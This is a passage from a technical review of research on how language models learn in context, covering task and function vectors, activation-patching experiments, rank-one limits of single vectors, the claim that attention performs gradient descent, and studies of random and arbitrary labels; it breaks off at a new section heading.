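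What the network learns depends on its training data. When Bu and colleagues trained it on question–answer sentences, such as a question about Japan's capital followed by "Tokyo", it learned to retrieve the task direction a without the item direction b. This is because a word like "capital" supplies the task direction but not the one that separates Japan from China. Training on lists of demonstrations, the format used at test time, worked less well. The demonstrations and the query sometimes share an item direction by chance, and the network memorises some of these coincidences. Its retrieved vector then mixes a with b, and in their simulation the test error stayed at about 20%. Unlike this work, most proofs about in-context learning assume that training prompts look like test prompts.

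The theory's guarantees cover a new task only if its direction is a sum of learned task directions with nonnegative weights, though the direction that separates the items can be entirely new. If a prompt demonstrates two or three tasks at once, the model would probably retrieve a weighted average of their directions, as in the blending version of the list model. Bu and colleagues compare this to Bayesian averaging over tasks.

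Each task in the theory has only two possible answers, and the same shift turns every input into its output. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector produced antonyms in both directions, which a fixed shift cannot do, so language models must also use other mechanisms. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual questions with one-token answers.

### Selecting a method, then fitting

A model might also retrieve part of the solution and fit the rest. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression with inputs of 16 numbers. In each task, the output depended on only one of four fixed, non-overlapping sets of four numbers, with new weights for every prompt. A model needs about four demonstrations to find the weights if it has identified the set, and may need up to 16 if it has not.

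Because the best strategy is known, the researchers could infer from the errors what the model was doing during training. At first it treated all four sets alike, fitting 16 weights with a preference for solutions that leave most of them at zero, and its hidden states for the four sets overlapped. Then the states for one set separated from the rest, and for that set the model switched to fitting four weights. Later the other three separated as well, and the model reached the best strategy for all four. Han and colleagues call the separation of the states "task encoding" and the use of a method suited to each set "task decoding". They conclude that the two develop together.

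They checked this by patching the average layer 5 activation for one set into prompts for another. Midway through training, swapping among the three sets that the model could not yet tell apart raised the error only a little, but swapping with the separated set raised it sharply. After training, every swap raised the error, while patching in the average for the correct set reduced it. The average covered many prompts with different weights, so it could indicate which four numbers mattered but could hardly contain the weights. In this model, the task vector selects a smaller regression problem, which the model still has to solve using the demonstrations.

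A model trained on a different mixture of tasks did not form distinct task vectors. The mixture contained ordinary linear regression, regression with few active inputs, a bent linear rule and a quadratic rule. The model learned the first three, but their hidden states overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that these three tasks depended on many of the same heads. Han and colleagues conjecture that one regression method solved all three, so the model did not have to encode which task it was given. If they are right, task vectors are a sign that a model must choose between methods, and a model that always fits functions in the same way might have none. The results for the eight-layer models on linear regression are consistent with this.

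It is less clear that these results extend to language models. Han and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on two groups of six tasks with similar inputs. In one group, the model had to pick out the first word of a given type, such as a noun. In the other, it had to apply an unnamed logical operation to two binary numbers. They measured how well the hidden state before the answer identified the task, by assigning each state the most common task among its ten nearest states from other prompts. Task decodability is 1 if every state is identified correctly. It tended to be higher on tasks that the model did well. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the training of OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model, but gradually.

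To test whether better encoding causes better answers, researchers fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama on the tasks. They also tried changing the prompt instead of the weights.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
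| Last 10 layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Changed prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the early layers helped most, as expected if they identify the task. But prompting gave the highest decodability in both groups and much lower accuracy, and training the last layers raised accuracy on the logic tasks by 40 points without changing decodability. Identifying the task is therefore not enough for high accuracy, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail at either stage. The decodability score also depends on which tasks they compare, because tasks with very different inputs would be easy to tell apart even if the model had not worked out the rule. None of the tasks required several steps of reasoning.

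### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a prompt on a transformer layer is mathematically the same as a small change to the layer's weights. This seems to support the gradient-descent account, and the derivation is short enough to check whether it does.

Let A(x) be the output of attention at the query when the prompt contains nothing else, and let A(C, x) be the output when the context C is present. The difference is the vector that the context adds:

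δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

The feedforward network that follows starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. With the context, it computes W(A(x) + δ). To get the same result without the context, the weights must change by some ΔW for which

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W(A(x) + δ), which means ΔW A(x) = Wδ.

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest entries overall, measured by the sum of their squares, is

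ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The matrix WδA(x)ᵀ/‖A(x)‖² maps A(x) to Wδ, because A(x)ᵀA(x) = ‖A(x)‖². It has rank one, since all its outputs lie along Wδ. Adding it to W leaves the response to any input orthogonal to A(x) unchanged.

For example, let W leave its input unchanged, let A(x) be (2, 0), and let the context add δ = (0, 1). The feedforward network then receives (2, 1). To produce the same input without the context, ΔW must turn (2, 0) into (0, 1), so it adds half of the first number to the second. For another query with A(x) = (4, 0) and the same δ, the network should receive (4, 1). The old ΔW would give (4, 2), so this query requires a ΔW that adds a quarter instead of half. The added vector is the same for both queries but the equivalent weight change is different, so the vector is the simpler description of this case.

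Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes from each new context token as steps of gradient descent. They note that any sequence of changes can be written this way. For instance, a weight that goes from 1 to 7 to 3 has followed gradient descent with a step size of 1, first on the loss −6w and then on the loss 4w. These losses do not measure how well the model performs any task. This algebraic identity also holds for untrained networks, for prompts without a task, and for networks that use recurrence instead of attention. On its own, the identity only restates an added vector as a weight change, so it is not evidence of optimization.

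The weight changes amount to learning only in special cases. If attention is linear, each demonstration combines its input and output in one token, and the model has particular weights, the equivalent change is exactly one gradient step on the squared error over all the demonstrations. Like the proof by von Oswald and colleagues, this proof shows that suitable weights exist.

In a transformer pretrained on linear regression, they calculated the weight changes equivalent to adding examples to the prompt and compared them with the changes from training the feedforward weights on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced test error similarly and pointed in similar directions. This goes a little further than the algebra, because it is evidence that the regression model's context acts like training on a relevant objective. But the comparison covers only models trained on the kind of problem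 where other researchers had already found gradient-like behaviour. In a separate check, the original and rewritten forward passes of a ten-layer model agreed to about one part in a million, which only confirms the algebra.

They also looked for a single weight change that would work for all queries. For a one-layer regression model, they calculated the weight change for each of up to 100 queries and fitted one matrix to them. Fitting to more queries made the matrix more accurate on new ones, and it came close to the accuracy of the full prompt. This matrix is the weight-space counterpart of a query-independent task vector. The result shows that one matrix can approximately replace the prompt in this small model, but because they fitted the matrix afterwards, it doesn't show that the forward pass computes it.

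In real transformers, residual connections also carry the attention output past the feedforward network. The added δ therefore also reaches later layers directly, and no change to W can replace that part. Dherin and colleagues' full result combines a matrix change with an added vector. They compare the matrix change to the small weight edits that researchers use to alter facts stored in a model, and the vector to task vectors and function vectors.

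### Fitting a few coordinates

The addition experiments by Hu and colleagues suggested a way to combine the two accounts, because a known operation needed only one new value. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, express a similar idea as regression. In their model, every task has weights of the form

w = Uβ

The matrix U is the same for all tasks and picks out r directions in the d-dimensional input space, where r is much smaller than d. The list β has r numbers and identifies the task. With d = 100 and r = 3, for example, a model that already had U would have to estimate three numbers from the demonstrations instead of 100. The model could learn U in pretraining and estimate β from the prompt.

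Tang and colleagues analyse ridge regression as a stand-in for in-context learning. They prove that its prediction splits exactly into a regression on the r relevant directions and a leakage term from the others. The error in β depends on r but not on d. Leakage arises because irrelevant directions can correlate with relevant ones by chance in a small set of demonstrations, and its size depends on how much the inputs vary in the irrelevant directions. The bound assumes Gaussian inputs whose relevant and irrelevant parts are independent, or nearly so. It describes a statistical method, and Tang and colleagues say it does not prove how a transformer learns in context.

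The Bayesian and regression accounts give the same answer in this setting, as they do when the family of tasks contains every line. If β has a Gaussian prior and the outputs have Gaussian noise, the posterior mean of β given the demonstrations is the ridge estimate on the r directions, with the penalty set by the noise.

They then looked for a small set of relevant directions in Llama 3 8B. The tasks were 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. They compared the model's run on a clean prompt with its run on a corrupted one, for instance with the labels shuffled. At layer 30, they found the directions in the query token's hidden state that varied most consistently with the target, and copied only those from the clean run into the corrupted one.

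| Patched from the clean run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| 73 selected directions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0% |
| The whole hidden state | 65.5% |
| Clean prompt, for comparison | 66.0% |

The 73 directions recovered 79% of the lost accuracy, and the rest of the hidden state recovered none. In another test, Tang and colleagues injected the state for a different relation. The model switched to that relation's answer 58.8% of the time with the selected directions, 2.3% with the same number of random directions, and 3.3% with directions from unrelated relations.

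This shows that the information is concentrated in few directions, but the information may be the answer rather than the task. Both runs used the same query, and layer 30 is almost at the end of a 32-layer model, so the clean run may already have computed "Tokyo" and the patch could have delivered it. The swaps between relations have the same problem, because they used entities that take part in both relations, and the injected state may have contained the other relation's answer. The depth is also suspicious, because patching had almost no effect up to layer 14 and its effect rose steeply only after layer 21, whereas Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked best at intermediate layers. Patching the same directions from a run with a different query would show whether they carry β or the answer.

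## Tasks that one vector fails to carry

Under the linear combination conjecture, a patched task vector acts as a single demonstration, so it can support only a rank-one map. It should therefore fail on some tasks that the model learns easily from a full prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives this limit and tests for it in a language model.

### Why one demonstration cannot teach a swap

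Let the patched vector hold a combined input u and a combined output v. Gradient descent that starts from zero and has only this pair to fit produces the matrix

W = c v uᵀ

for some number c. Further steps change only c, because the error left after each step is still a multiple of v. The prediction for a query x is c(u·x)v, so every prediction lies along v.

Now suppose that a task requires W to turn x into y and also y into x. Any rank-one map has the form W = a bᵀ, so

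y = Wx = (b·x) a and x = Wy = (b·y) a.

Both x and y are multiples of a, so y = kx for some number k. Then Wy = W(kx) = kWx = ky = k²x. The task requires Wy = x, so k² = 1 and y is either x or −x.

The vectors x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) are neither equal nor opposite, so no rank-one map can swap them. Two demonstrations, x → y and y → x, are enough, because the matrix y xᵀ + x yᵀ has rank two and swaps them. Adding the demonstrations together before fitting gives the single example (1, 1) → (1, 1). This example is still correct for the task, but the matrix fitted to it maps both x and y to (½, ½), an even mixture of the two answers.

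### Mixing a mapping with its inverse

To test whether a language model has this limit, the researchers wrote prompts that mix a mapping with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each query still has one right answer, here "d". They used Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. The one-direction figures below average the results for the mapping alone and its inverse alone.

| Task | One direction: full prompt | One direction: vector | Mixed: full prompt | Mixed: vector |
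|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 82.5% | 77% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 83% | 76% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 90.5% | 81.5% | 64% | 43% |
| Present and gerund | 99.5% | 96% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past | 98.5% | 93.5% | 52% | 33% |
| Present and past participle | 88% | 73.5% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 91% | 83.5% | 76% | 51% |
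| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

On the letter task, the patched model usually gave the right letter but used the wrong case about half the time, much like the even mixture in the example. The paper matches the two exceptions to the two cases that the proof allows. Copying is y = x, and the paper treats antonyms as y = −x.

In-context learning gets worse on most of the mixed tasks. With the full prompt, accuracy on past tenses fell from 98.5% to 52%, so part of the vector's drop in accuracy comes from the model doing worse at the task. This doesn't explain the whole drop, because the vector also fell further behind the full prompt. It kept 84–96% of the prompt's accuracy in one direction, but only 51–67% on the eight mixed tasks where it failed. Letter case and gerunds show this most clearly, since the full prompt still did well on both.

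The rank-one explanation has a more basic problem, which is that it rules out too much. If every prediction lay along v, a vector for capitalising would favour the same letter for every query, or at most two letters, depending on the sign of u·x. Yet the vector capitalised 91% of letters correctly. Later layers must therefore get much of the answer from the query by some other route, and then the proof no longer applies. For instance, suppose the model copies the query by default and the vector adds a rank-one correction to the copy:

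x + (b·x) a, with a = (−1, 1) and b = (1, −1)

This swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1). No evidence suggests that Llama swaps letters this way, but the rank-one limit alone is not enough to predict that it will fail.

A simpler possibility is that each vector handles only one direction. It would then correctly answer about half of the mixed queries it could otherwise get right, or 48% for both letter case and gerunds. The vectors actually scored 55% and 41%. For the other six tasks, the same calculation gives 37–47%, and the vectors scored 33–51%.

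A single vector could fail to switch the case of letters for at least two reasons. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, each example contributes its own task signal to the vector, so "a → A" might contribute a signal for capitals and "B → b" one for small letters, leaving a sum that favours neither. Alternatively, the choice of case could come from the dummy query used to extract the vector. In a full prompt, the last token can use the query "D" to follow the examples that start with a capital. A vector extracted with "D" as the dummy query might then carry only "use a small letter", which is wrong for the query "e". Comparing accuracy on real queries that have the same case as the dummy query with accuracy on those that don't would distinguish these explanations.

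This account also fits the tasks that do not fail. Copying has only one direction, and antonym inputs and outputs are both adjectives, so there is no output type to confuse. The paper's own explanation requires the vectors for "happy" and "sad" to be opposites, which is doubtful because the words have so much in common. Yang and colleagues describe existing explanations of why task vectors work as preliminary, which seems fair here.

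Whatever its cause, the failure gives little reason to reject either main account. A model that retrieves functions could choose between "capitalise" and "use a small letter" after reading the query, and a model that fits functions could fit a higher-rank map to the ten separate demonstrations. Both would succeed with the full prompt but could fail with one extracted vector. The result does count against Hendel and colleagues' equation as a general description, because for these tasks a single vector that does not depend on the query does not replace the demonstrations.

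### Patching in several vectors

If one vector helps the model as much as one demonstration, several vectors should help as much as several demonstrations. The researchers tested this on Llama 13B by extracting vectors from separate prompts and patching one into every arrow of a few-shot prompt, instead of only the last arrow. The table gives average accuracy on the mixed tasks.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No patch | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
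|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added 1 to 2 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs, though there was a gain all four times. On translation, they made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy with up to three demonstrations. These results give little support to the rank explanation, since one demonstration and two vectors should together support a map of rank three. But they don't clearly refute it, because every vector came from a prompt that mixed both directions. If the vectors all held nearly the same mixture, adding more would help little. A stronger test would use one vector from each direction.

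The same experiment tests whether a vector is as effective as exactly one demonstration. On factual tasks the two perform about equally, at 68.8% for the vector alone and 69.5% for a single ordinary demonstration. On tasks such as plurals and verb forms, the vector reached 85.2% and one demonstration only 56.2%. A demonstration that combines ten others could well be better than one chosen at random. The 2026 version of the paper moves towards this reading by replacing the linear combination conjecture with a looser one, that a task vector encodes a single representative demonstration distilled from the original ones. The rank argument still holds, since it depends only on there being one demonstration.

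### Rules that need several examples

A single example such as "China → Beijing" is nearly enough to identify the capital-city task, but no single example can show the length at which a string's label changes. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA 7B on both kinds of task. In the string-length task, the model had to label strings of one to ten random characters 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. One demonstration raised its accuracy on capitals from 0% to 70%, but it needed more than seven to pass 80% on string length.

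Patching the hidden state from the last arrow worked for capitals but gave near-chance results for string length. The researchers then recorded the hidden state at every "0" and "1" answer in the demonstrations and patched these states into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but random answers. Patching in the middle layers restored much of the lost accuracy. They call the patched states rule vectors. The table includes four other tests with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%.

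| Rule for answering 1 | Full prompt | Task vector, averaged over prompts | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of a's and b's longer than 5 | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| String of mixed letters longer than 5 | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit of at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 examples | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 16 examples | 71% | 56% | 61% |

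Zheng and colleagues report that rule vectors beat the task vector on all these tasks, but on digits the averaged task vector did slightly better. On the other four rows, rule vectors recovered 43–59% of the full prompt's advantage over guessing, while the task vector recovered 14–39%. Both kinds of vector therefore carry only part of the rule.

The comparison is also uneven because the rule-vector test patches one state for every demonstration, while the task-vector test patches a single state. Patching the last arrow may also erase information the model needs. A string's length is spread over several tokens, and if the model counts them early on and stores the count at the arrow, the patch would erase it. Adding a vector, as Todd and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

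Rule vectors seem to hold more than a record of each pair. When Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encode string length, accuracy fell sharply in early layers but hardly changed around layer 13, where patching works best. By that depth, the states can convey the rule without the length itself. For capitals, the rule vectors worked best at earlier layers than the task vector did, as if the model first encoded the task at the answers and then gathered it at the last arrow. They found no sign of this second step for string length.

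This result is the easiest so far to reconcile with von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which each demonstration's contribution stays separate and the query draws on all of them. But a model choosing between stored rules could also leave its evidence spread over the demonstrations and add it up at the end. The slow improvement with more examples fits both explanations too, since each new string could either narrow an estimate of the boundary or eliminate candidates from a list of boundaries. The experiments are evidence against compression into the last token, at least for LLaMA 7B, the only model tested.

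### Three thousand tasks

Most studies of task vectors use a few dozen short tasks, which the researchers usually write. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) collected 3,096 tasks for *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They started from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with sample answers, and had two Qwen models write 30 input-output pairs for each suitable instruction. The tasks ranged from classifying a topic to rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole.

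Many tasks have no single right answer, so another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, once for giving the right kind of answer and once for correctness. A person scored 50 of the answers, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. The vector came from a prompt with six demonstrations and a dummy query, as in the original method.

Vectors again worked best at an intermediate depth, layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. But even at the best layer, Llama's average mark for correctness was under 3 out of 10. Marks for giving the right kind of answer were consistently higher, which suggests that the vector often conveys what an answer should look like but not how to work it out.

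Most of the successes were on tasks with a single operation. Llama translated a whole sentence into French with the vector, but rephrased it in English without the vector. The vector can therefore work for long outputs, perhaps because the model can continue from the first French words. With the vector, Llama also turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". Failures were concentrated in tasks with several steps, such as sorting a list or classifying several items. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model named a category for each item with the full prompt, but with the vector it only listed the items in different orders.

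Tikhonov and colleagues examined one such task, in which the language model read a car advertisement and had to write the car's colour, city and model in JSON, a format that puts a label before each value. They compared a vector patched at the arrow with hidden states taken from the matching points inside the last demonstration's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 advertisements.

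| Next token | No patch | Vector at the arrow | State from the matching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow did not help with any part of the answer. The later states improved the labels, but this is weak evidence that they encode a subtask, because the labels are the same in every demonstration and the state before "color" may simply contain that word. The values are better evidence. In one example, the state from just before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "gray", the right colour for the new car, so that state must have carried something like "now give the colour" rather than the demonstration's own answer.

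This agrees with the timing that Li and colleagues found on tasks with mixed outputs, where the signal for each operation formed just before the model needed it. It fits equally well with a retrieve-and-apply account, in which the model calls one function after another, and with an account in which the model solves a new small fitting problem at each step. For this task, it rules out the idea that the hidden state at the arrow contains everything about the task. JSON extraction was the only compound task that Tikhonov and colleagues analyzed in this way, so their explanation for the other failures remains a hypothesis.

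### Finding a negation and finding its reach

A vector can carry one task but not another on the same sentences. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J and Qwen 3 4B two tasks on sentences from online reviews. One task was to pick out the negating word, and the other was to pick out the part of the sentence it affects, which linguists call its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". The prompts for the scope task marked the negating word.

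On the first task, function vectors and task vectors both reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen at the best layers. On scope, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the method and the answer format. The test counted only sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so a failure of in-context learning cannot directly explain the gap.

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two possible reasons: models may struggle to recognise tasks that require extracting several tokens, or they may not grasp scope from the examples. The first does not easily explain why one of their formats, which asks only for the last word of the scope, also gave weak results. The scores with ten demonstrations give the second some support. GPT-J reached 56.9% when it had to write out the scope, barely above the 55.7% of a simple baseline, and both models did far worse than the baseline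 on the last word. Some of the sentences counted as correct in the vector test may therefore have been right by chance, in which case the model had not worked out a rule for the vector to carry.

Task vectors did better than function vectors on negation scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing the hidden state helps by removing results already computed there. Replacing it might instead hurt performance on string length, and neither study tested which effect is larger. The negation results don't help decide between the two accounts of in-context learning, because a model's failure to learn the scope rule doesn't show whether it failed to retrieve the rule or failed to fit it.

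### Relations between numbers

In-context learning itself stalls on ordered relations. A function gives one output for each input, but a relation such as "less than" links each number to many others. In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) described a relation in words and then listed neighbouring pairs, 1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on up to some number k. The model had to label up to 50 other pairs as true or false, including pairs with numbers beyond k. They also tested "divides", as in 3 divides 12.

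Most of the five open models did poorly on "less than", and extra examples made no observable difference. On "divides", three improved with more examples, but only within a limited range. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on "less than" from the start, and improved on "divides" until about 40 examples, then levelled off. It did noticeably worse when the same numbers appeared in binary.

Dutta and colleagues explain the plateau through the gradient-descent account. On that view, each demonstration adds a rank-one update to the model's effective weights, so k demonstrations produce a change of rank at most

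min(k, d)

where d is the length of a hidden state. Once k exceeds d, further examples add nothing. In support, they trained a small transformer with d = 16 on linear regression, and its error stopped falling at about 16 examples. But any method that solves the regression would level off there, because 16 exact examples determine 16 weights. Nor does the bound fit the language models, whose hidden states have thousands of entries, 4,096 in the case of Llama 3 8B. Even the longest prompts had only 150 examples.

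The prompts may be a better explanation. Their examples included only true pairs, and the model had to judge dozens of pairs in a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop on binary numbers slightly favors retrieval over fitting the relation, since the order of the numbers was the same and only the notation was less familiar. But binary strings are also longer and harder to read correctly, which would hurt a model that fitted the relation too.

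The study also plotted task vectors for the three kinds of prompt. As the number of examples grew, vectors from longer prompts overlapped more and more with those from shorter ones, starting at about 40 examples for "less than" and 60 for "divides". Dutta and colleagues read this as the representation reaching its capacity, but the vectors would also stop changing if they already encoded the right task. Their main experiments did not patch the vectors into other prompts, which could distinguish between these explanations.

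## Tests on behaviour: order, wrong labels and unfamiliar functions

If a model fits a function to its demonstrations, its answers should change in particular ways when the demonstrations change. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by reordering the examples, giving them wrong labels, or demonstrating a function that is probably new to the model. Such tests could distinguish fitting from selection, which patching alone cannot do.

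### From regression models to language models

Most of the evidence that transformers run gradient descent comes from small models trained only on regression problems. Shen and colleagues doubt that this evidence applies to models trained on text. Part of their argument concerns the weights that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand.

One of those weights holds the step size divided by the number of demonstrations, so it would have to change whenever that number changed. But a language model uses the same weights for prompts of any length. Softmax attention partly solves this problem because its attention weights add up to one, which turns a sum over the demonstrations into an average.

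The hand-written weights are also mostly zeros. LLaMA 7B has hidden states with 4,096 entries, and if an input and an output each took up that many, more than 99.99% of the entries would be zero in the matrices that match the query with the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real matrices. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the number of zeros depends on how a model lays out its information. Rotating every hidden state and adjusting the weights to match would make most of the zeros nonzero without changing the computation.

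They also compared versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its few-shot ability hardly changed over this period, while its weights kept changing. They conclude that an explanation must cover a whole family of weights, not one special setting. That is fair, but different weights can carry out the same algorithm, so the changes in the weights are not evidence against the gradient descent explanation itself.

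### Changing the order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues then gave a real model, LLaMA 7B, eight demonstrations from AGNews, a set of news items labelled by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much its next-word probabilities varied with the order. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the same eight examples, changing its weights by gradient descent. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any version of fine-tuning. Qwen 7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

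Full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, so any order effect shows that a model is not doing exactly this. Gradient descent that updates after each example is sensitive to order, so testing for it requires comparing the size of the order effects.

The design of the experiment makes that comparison difficult. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, measured sensitivity to order every 20 passes, and report that it shrank as training went on. To see why, suppose the rule is to add two numbers, the demonstrations are (1, 0) → 1 and (1, 1) → 2, and the two weights start at zero with a step size of 0.5. For the query (1, 0), one pass in this order gives a prediction of 1.25, and one pass in the reverse order gives 1, which is correct. After 20 passes in the first order the prediction is 1.001, so order has almost no effect. A model that went through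 its prompt once would be more like fine-tuning after the first pass, when order effects can be large.

The experiment also changed LLaMA's weights, whereas the gradient-descent account concerns a small predictor that the model holds in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate such a predictor by updating one matrix in a single layer, and the order of the examples still mattered less than it did in in-context learning. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model that might hold such a predictor.

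Order effects can also have a cause unrelated to either account. In Gemma 2, function-vector heads tend to give later demonstrations more weight when information cannot pass between the demonstrations. This weighting would make a model sensitive to order whether it was selecting a function or fitting one.

In the same study, LLaMA 7B classified 42% of the news items correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512, which is comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may help the model recognise a task it already knows. They also compared the ten most likely next words, and found less overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. However, two fine-tuned versions of the model, with different learning rates or numbers of training passes, also tended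 to overlap little, so a small overlap doesn't show that in-context learning uses a different kind of algorithm.

### The claim that language models fine-tune themselves

The strongest claim for gradient descent in real language models is older. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves when they read demonstrations. Their argument starts from what one attention head adds at the query by attending to the demonstrations. Without the softmax, this is

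Σᵢ (V xᵢ)(K xᵢ · q) = ΔW q, where ΔW = Σᵢ (V xᵢ)(K xᵢ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the hidden state at a demonstration token and q is the query. The learned matrix K determines how well the two match, and V determines what the head copies. The gradient step in linear regression has the same form, with an error in place of V xᵢ and an input in place of K xᵢ. Dai and colleagues therefore treat V xᵢ as a gradient that the model computes in its forward pass.

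V xᵢ is an error only for some weights, though, such as those von Oswald and colleagues chose for their construction. With other weights, the same formula describes a head that copies words.

Dai and colleagues also compared the two processes in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the demonstrations from its prompt, one at a time and in the same order, so the argument that full-batch descent ignores order does not apply to their version. Fine-tuning and the prompt changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues disputed these measurements in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) because untrained models, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high.

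### Random labels

A model that fits a function needs correct pairs of inputs and outputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether language models need them too. For 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, they wrote prompts with 16 demonstrations, then replaced each demonstration's label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative".

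The experiments used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. Each model answered in two ways, by predicting the label from the text and by scoring how probable the text was given each label. In nearly all of these 12 set-ups, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

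Other changes did more harm. Replacing the real label options with random English words lowered the scores of models that predicted the label by 5 to 16 points. Taking the example inputs from unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When either the inputs or the labels were left out, models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the available answers.

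Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs with labels. This fits retrieval well. A model that built a classifier from scratch would learn nothing useful from random labels, since good reviews would be labelled "positive" about as often as "negative". But a model that started from its own classifier and took a small gradient step would also keep most of its accuracy with random labels, so the result counts mainly against fitting from scratch.

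The result also has exceptions. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 points on one financial news dataset when the labels were random. Several of the models that predicted the label did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so changing the labels could not lower their scores much.

### Recognising a task and learning one

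A year later, Pan and colleagues showed that the effect of wrong labels depends on model size. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families: GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion weights, LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion, and OPT, Meta's earlier open models, with 350 million to 66 billion. They used three kinds of label to separate recognising a task from learning one.

| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use | With larger models and more demonstrations |
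|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Best accuracy throughout |
| Random | Recognition only | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols | Learning only | Accuracy rises, steeply in the largest models |

In the last condition, they removed all instructions and drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. A fixed assignment would have let models exploit existing associations, such as their tendency to link "0" with negative sentiment.

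Even the smallest models could recognise tasks. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by around 10 points and the smallest OPT model by around 5. Learning required larger models, since small ones did about equally badly with arbitrary labels however many demonstrations they received. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

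This helps to explain the result of Min and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments with 16 demonstrations on models of at most 13 billion weights. The performance gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models, so those models must be using the pairing of inputs with labels.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked task recognition and task learning through pretraining. They found that the two abilities compete, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger.

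### Flipped and identical labels in newer models

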